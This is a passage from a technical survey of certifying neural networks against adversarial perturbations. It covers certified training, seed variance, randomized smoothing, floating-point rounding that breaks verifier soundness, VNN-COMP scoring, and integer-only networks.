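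Melis and colleagues' own two networks, which share a seven-layer architecture, allow a closer comparison. The one trained only on attacks, introduced earlier, has 41.99 percent accuracy under attack and almost no proofs. The one trained for certification has 36.69 percent accuracy under attack and 35.84 percent certified accuracy. The first network's accuracy under attack is therefore 6.15 points higher than the second's certified accuracy. Of that difference, 5.30 points come from the second network's lower accuracy under attack, and only 0.85 from the gap between attack and proof. Training for certification also lowered accuracy without an attack from 73.55 to 53.69 percent.

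How much training for certification reduces accuracy under attack depends on the task. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the network trained for certification was slightly more accurate under attack (94.64 percent) than the one trained only on attacks (93.83 percent).

Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the training loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains why the loosest bounds work best for this. Interval bounds change more smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent can reduce them more easily than tighter bounds. Training on intervals alone restricts the network heavily, and newer methods therefore mix two losses:

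(1 − α) · (loss on the input an attack found) + α · (loss computed from interval bounds).

Branch and bound then verifies the finished network with much tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues replace the first term with one that rewards the network for giving the same class probabilities on attacked images as an adversarially trained teacher gives on clean ones. In their tests on TinyImageNet, lowering α at first raised standard accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, but below a certain value certified accuracy collapsed while the other two kept rising.

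At 8/255, this method's certified accuracy is only 0.56 points higher than that of training on intervals alone, but its accuracy without an attack is 5.18 points higher. The best certified ReLU network has therefore improved mainly in accuracy without an attack.

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can also rank networks differently. Melis and colleagues used De Palma's method to retrain a network in their own setup at 2/255. It reached 69.97 percent accuracy under attack and 59.80 percent certified accuracy, compared with 68.38 and 65.20 percent for a network trained with their own method. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, and the first network's range contains the second's, so these results don't show which is more robust.

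### Variation between training seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. The networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network at a radius of 0.007. It certified an average of 54.3 percent of the images as robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. For networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

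For comparison, the largest improvement in certified robustness that Le and Cao found in eleven papers was 9.85 points, and none of those papers reported confidence intervals. But many of the networks in those papers were trained for certification, which may make results more stable than the ordinary training of Le and Cao's networks. Le and Cao also count an image as certified only if the proof finishes within five minutes, so the seeds may affect how easy a network is to verify more than how robust it is.

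On MNIST, networks with many proofs on the first 50 images also had many on the other 50, so the choice of images does not explain the variation. The link was much weaker on the Mars photographs.

Small differences in certified accuracy between training methods should be interpreted with care. Melis and colleagues report certified accuracies of 35.84 and 35.60 percent at 8/255 for their method with the same hyperparameters. This 0.24-point difference is almost as large as the 0.32 points by which the higher figure exceeds De Palma's published result.

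### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a smoothed version of the network, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class. COMMIT and MMCert use variants of this idea.

If the adversary moves the input by a distance that is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies before and after the move have nearly the same distribution, so the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has probability p above one half, no Euclidean change shorter than

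σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples. If the network assigns all 100,000 samples to the same class, p is at least 0.99993, with an error probability of 0.1 percent. The certified radius is then 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25, which is the largest any network can get from that many samples.

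Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, list certified accuracies for standard smoothing on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.3 | 60.2 | 43.4 | 26.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65.2 | 54.1 | 41.3 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 9.34 | 0 |

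More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. The zeros at radius 1 for the lower noise level and at radius 2 for the higher one follow from the limit of 3.81σ, so they don't show that an attack succeeds at those radii.

Dhar and colleagues report higher figures for a network that combines smoothing with Lipschitz constraints, such as 36.5 percent at radius 1. They state that stacking blocks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 gives a network whose constant is also at most 2. This isn't true in general, because two maps that each double a distance can together quadruple it.

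The 60.2 percent at radius 0.25 and the 35.84 percent at 8/255 measure robustness to different sets of changes, so they can't be compared directly. By the conversion used earlier for Lipschitz networks, a Euclidean radius of 0.25 covers simultaneous changes to every value only up to about 1.1/255. Covering all changes of up to 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74. However, the Euclidean set also includes changing a single value by 64/255, which the 8/255 limit excludes.

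As with MMCert, the certificate covers only the vote, not an individual run of the original network. Because each certificate has an error probability of up to 0.1 percent, a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates on average, whereas a correct deterministic proof has no such error probability.

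## From a proof about real numbers to the program that runs

The proofs described so far treat inputs, weights and margins as exact real numbers. A deployed network computes in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after almost every operation. If a verifier proves that the worst-case margin is 0.00001, but rounding can lower the computed margin by 0.00002, the deployed network may still make an error. The verifier also rounds, which can push its lower bound above the true minimum.

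### The same sum in two orders

The common 32-bit format stores 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but not the next one, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The result of a short sum therefore depends on the order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The 64-bit format gives 1 both times, but as *No Soundness in the Real World* points out, the same thing happens there at 2^53.

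Softmax divides by a long sum, and rounding can make the result depend on the order in which the program adds the terms. Suppose one token has an exponentiated score of 1 and a value of 1, and 1,000 others each have an exponentiated score of 2^−24 and a value of 0. In exact arithmetic, the total is about 1.00006 and the output is about 0.99994. If the margin is defined as 0.99997 minus the output, it is positive, and a proof of robustness would be correct. A 32-bit program that starts with the largest term rounds away each small term as it is added. The total and the output are then both 1, so the margin is negative and the program makes an error. Adding the small terms first gives the right answer.

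The scores and the weighted average of the values are also long sums. Graphics processors split such sums among many units and combine the partial results, so the order of addition depends on the hardware and the software. *No Soundness in the Real World* reports tests in which the order changed with the software library, the type of processor, and whether the network processed one image at a time or ten. On some systems, the order can also change from one run to the next.

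### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. If the order of operations can vary, the bounds must hold for the output of every possible order.

The paper tested eight verifiers, including Tjeng and colleagues' solver and two from the CROWN family, and found none of them practically sound. It also proves that interval arithmetic and several methods built on it lack this property in general. Computing the bounds in exact arithmetic would not help, because the bounds would still apply to the exact network, not to the program that runs. Researchers have also built networks that exploit rounding to mislead verifiers.

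Attacks that run the deployed program on each candidate have an advantage here, because any error they report is an error of that program, at least on that machine. Enumeration keeps its guarantee for the same reason, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has a formal proof of correctness. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, which are ordinary classifiers of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, and the looseness of that constant was not always enough to absorb the rounding.

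The radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in Euclidean distance. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search over 8-bit images found no error near any certified test image, which is evidence but not proof that the certificates hold there. Murray's explanation is that ordinary 32-bit networks have very small rounding errors and most images pass the check with room to spare, but the certifier doesn't verify either condition.

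### Near misses at VNN-COMP 2026

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a competition. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a robust network can have errors just outside the perturbation set.

For example, suppose the margin is 1.00005 − x on the interval [−1, 1]. It is never below 0.00005, so the network is robust. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.0001 would count as an allowed input, and its margin is −0.00005. One tool could prove the network robust while another returned x = 1.0001 as a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

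In 2026 the organisers checked each input against the original specification with no tolerance. They then recomputed the output in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks stored in the competition's file format.

| Input | Recomputed margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the perturbation set | any | incorrect |
| Inside | zero or below | correct, and any tool that answered "robust" is wrong |
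| Inside | above zero, by at most 10⁻⁴ | full points, but "robust" can still be correct |
| Inside | higher | incorrect |

In the example, x = 1.0001 now fails. The input x = 1 has a margin of 0.00005 and falls in the third row, so two contradictory answers can still both earn points, but a near miss no longer counts as evidence against a proof.

The recomputed output is also rounded. If the exact margin is 10⁻⁸ and the reference run returns 0, a tool with a valid proof about the exact network loses 150 points. Fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible, but another version or machine might give a different verdict. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise.

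### A perfect score that was wrong

A sound method can also lose its guarantee when it is implemented in code. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that Marabou proved robustness in all 200 problems of the vision transformer benchmark. α,β-CROWN, the only other tool listed for that benchmark, proved it in 79. A note below the results attributes a soundness problem, found after the competition, to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver that Marabou used. Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to how Marabou used the external solver.

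The competition couldn't have exposed the fault, because it counted a "robust" answer as wrong only if another tool produced a valid counterexample, and no tool found one for any of the 200 problems. The report's list of incorrect results therefore doesn't mention Marabou. This gap in the scoring led Zhou and colleagues to plant known counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

Simpler mistakes can also cause incorrect results. NeuralSAT gave 35 that year, and the organisers attribute all of them to constraints it read incorrectly.

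### Making an inexact solver's bound safe

Ataei encountered a related problem that did not involve a programming error. The second-order certificate for attention heads uses a numerical solver to compute an upper bound on a head's output. Such solvers stop when they are close enough to the optimum, so the bound they return can be slightly too low. In preliminary runs on synthetic heads, the bound was false in 230 of 60,154 cases (0.4 percent) because it was below a value already attained, by up to 0.00066.

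The remedy uses the multipliers that the solver returns along with its answer. A small linear program shows how it works. Suppose the task is to maximise x + y, where x and y lie between 0 and 3 and

x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 6.

The maximum is 2.8, at x = 1.6 and y = 1.2. Adding 0.4 times the first inequality to 0.2 times the second gives x + y ≤ 2.8, which proves that no larger value is possible.

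Suppose the solver returns 0.4 and 0.199. The right side becomes 2.794, which is below the true maximum. But the left side now falls short of x + y by 0.003x + 0.001y, which is at most 0.012 because neither variable exceeds 3. Adding 0.012 to 2.794 gives a valid bound of 2.806.

The method gives a valid bound for any nonnegative multipliers, and better multipliers make the bound tighter. The method requires a known range for every variable. Ataei applies the same idea to matrices and adds an allowance for rounding in the final calculation.

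On GPT-2, the safe bound exceeded the solver's own by a median of only 2 × 10⁻⁷. Since the solver no longer had to be very accurate, Ataei could stop it earlier, which made it five times faster. The result still applies to an attention head in exact arithmetic, so this kind of safe bound is sound in theory but doesn't account for rounding in GPT-2 itself.

### Rounding outward

Bound propagation methods can account for rounding error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three decimal places, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The sum of three such intervals runs from 0.999 to 1.002, which contains the exact answer, 1.

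This makes the bounds theoretically sound, but they are practically sound only if the verifier also accounts for the network's number format and order of operations. In the 32-bit sum from the start of this section, a verifier that computes 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 first and then adds 1 never needs to round, so its interval contains only 1. A program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 before subtracting returns 0. If the verifier uses that order too, its interval runs from 0 to 2 and covers both results.

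When the order of the terms is unknown, a verifier would have to find the order that gives the lowest result. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that sorting the terms from largest to smallest doesn't always produce that order, and conjectures that the problem is NP-hard. It concludes that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions, such as a deterministic system whose every detail is available to the verifier.

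Murray avoids the search for the worst order by using an error bound that holds for all of them. If a program adds n products and rounds each operation to the nearest number, the result differs from the exact sum by at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × (sum of the absolute values of the products),

apart from a tiny extra term for numbers close to zero. Here u is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers and 2^−11 for 16-bit numbers. With 3,072 inputs, the factor is 0.018 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic it is 348 percent, which makes the bound useless.

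Murray carries these errors through the network layer by layer and certifies an input if

(computed margin) − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin, and ε is the radius. E₁ bounds the rounding error at the clean input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within the radius. The proof needs both because only the exact network has a Lipschitz constant. Rounding can make the computed output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The proof therefore uses E₁ to bound the exact margin at the clean input, L·ε to bound how much the exact margin changes between the two inputs, and E₂ to bound the computed margin at the changed input. If the computed margin at the clean input is 0.5 and L·ε is 0.4, the input passes when E₁ and E₂ are each 0.03, since the total is 0.46, but fails when they are each 0.06, since the total is 0.52.

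The table shows the loss of certified accuracy, in percent. HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measured how far the 32-bit values differed from the 64-bit ones, which gives smaller allowances.

| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
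|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the input vector is long relative to the radius. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while L·ε grows with the radius. For CIFAR-10 the input vector is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST network with 62 classes. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since that EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses less than one point.

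Certifying an image takes a few milliseconds. The bounds on the weight matrices take longer, but need computing only once per network. Computing them in exact fractions takes tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray instead computes them in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, which takes 19.5 seconds and gives almost identical bounds.

A verifier's own rounding can prevent far more certifications. The released version of ERAN, an established verifier that also accounts for floating point, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks when it did its analysis in 32-bit arithmetic.

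Murray's result partly answers the pessimism of *No Soundness in the Real World*, because it holds for any order of additions, so the verifier doesn't need to know which order the hardware uses. It assumes that every operation uses the same number format and rounds to the nearest number. It also requires activation functions that cause no rounding, such as ReLU, so it doesn't cover the exponential in softmax. *TAO* (2025) computes rounding bounds for individual PyTorch operations, including layer normalisation and matrix products, but describes carrying these bounds through a whole deep network as impractical.

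### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For a ReLU network, the proof could list the splits and give multipliers for each final part, like the 0.4 and 0.2 above. The checker only has to confirm that the parts cover the whole perturbation set, then multiply and add in exact fractions. It doesn't rely on the solver that found the multipliers being correct, so a fault like the one behind Marabou's 200 proofs would make the check fail.

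But the verifier has to record a proof for every part, and a hard problem can have a very large number of parts. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers are tied to a particular base verifier, so they can't check the answers of most other tools.

A checker also needs an exact statement of what the proof is supposed to show. According to Roy and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB held back the development of checkable proofs because it gave queries no formal meaning. Version 2.0 defines that meaning, and they checked the definition's consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. The ONNX format for the networks still has no formal definition, so VNN-LIB has to take each network's meaning as given.

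Other projects check the verifier instead of its individual answers. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which automatically proves that a certifier's mathematical rules are sound for networks of any architecture. For ReLU, for example, it checks that the upper and lower lines enclose the function. Developers write the rules in a special language, separate from the software that applies them, so ProveSound can find a mistake in a formula but not in the library that implements it.

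Murray's certifier has a similar gap, because the proof assistant Rocq checked its theory but nobody has formally verified its program, which is ordinary Python code. The earlier certifier that Murray tested has a verified program, but its theorem assumes exact arithmetic. The machine-checked part of Murray's theory also covers only one order of additions, and extending it to every order relies on a textbook result.

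### Networks that use only whole numbers

Another option is to change the network so that there is less rounding to account for. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, as a way to make verification sound in practice.

Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, so different hardware gets the same result as long as the total fits in the bits available. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total has room for 131,071 such products, far more than the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. If the class scores are also whole numbers, the margin between them can't lie strictly between 0 and 1.

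Some rounding remains, because each layer usually scales its totals back down to 8 bits. A mixed-integer program can represent this step exactly. If the network divides a total z by 2^k and rounds down, the result is the only whole number y for which

2^k · y ≤ z ≤ 2^k · y + 2^k − 1.

But this adds a whole-number variable for every unit, including stable ReLUs, which need no binary variable in the exact-arithmetic program. Attention also needs a whole-number replacement for the exponential and the division in softmax, such as a table of precomputed values. The converted network may be less accurate than the original, and because it computes a different function, a certificate for one does not apply to the other.
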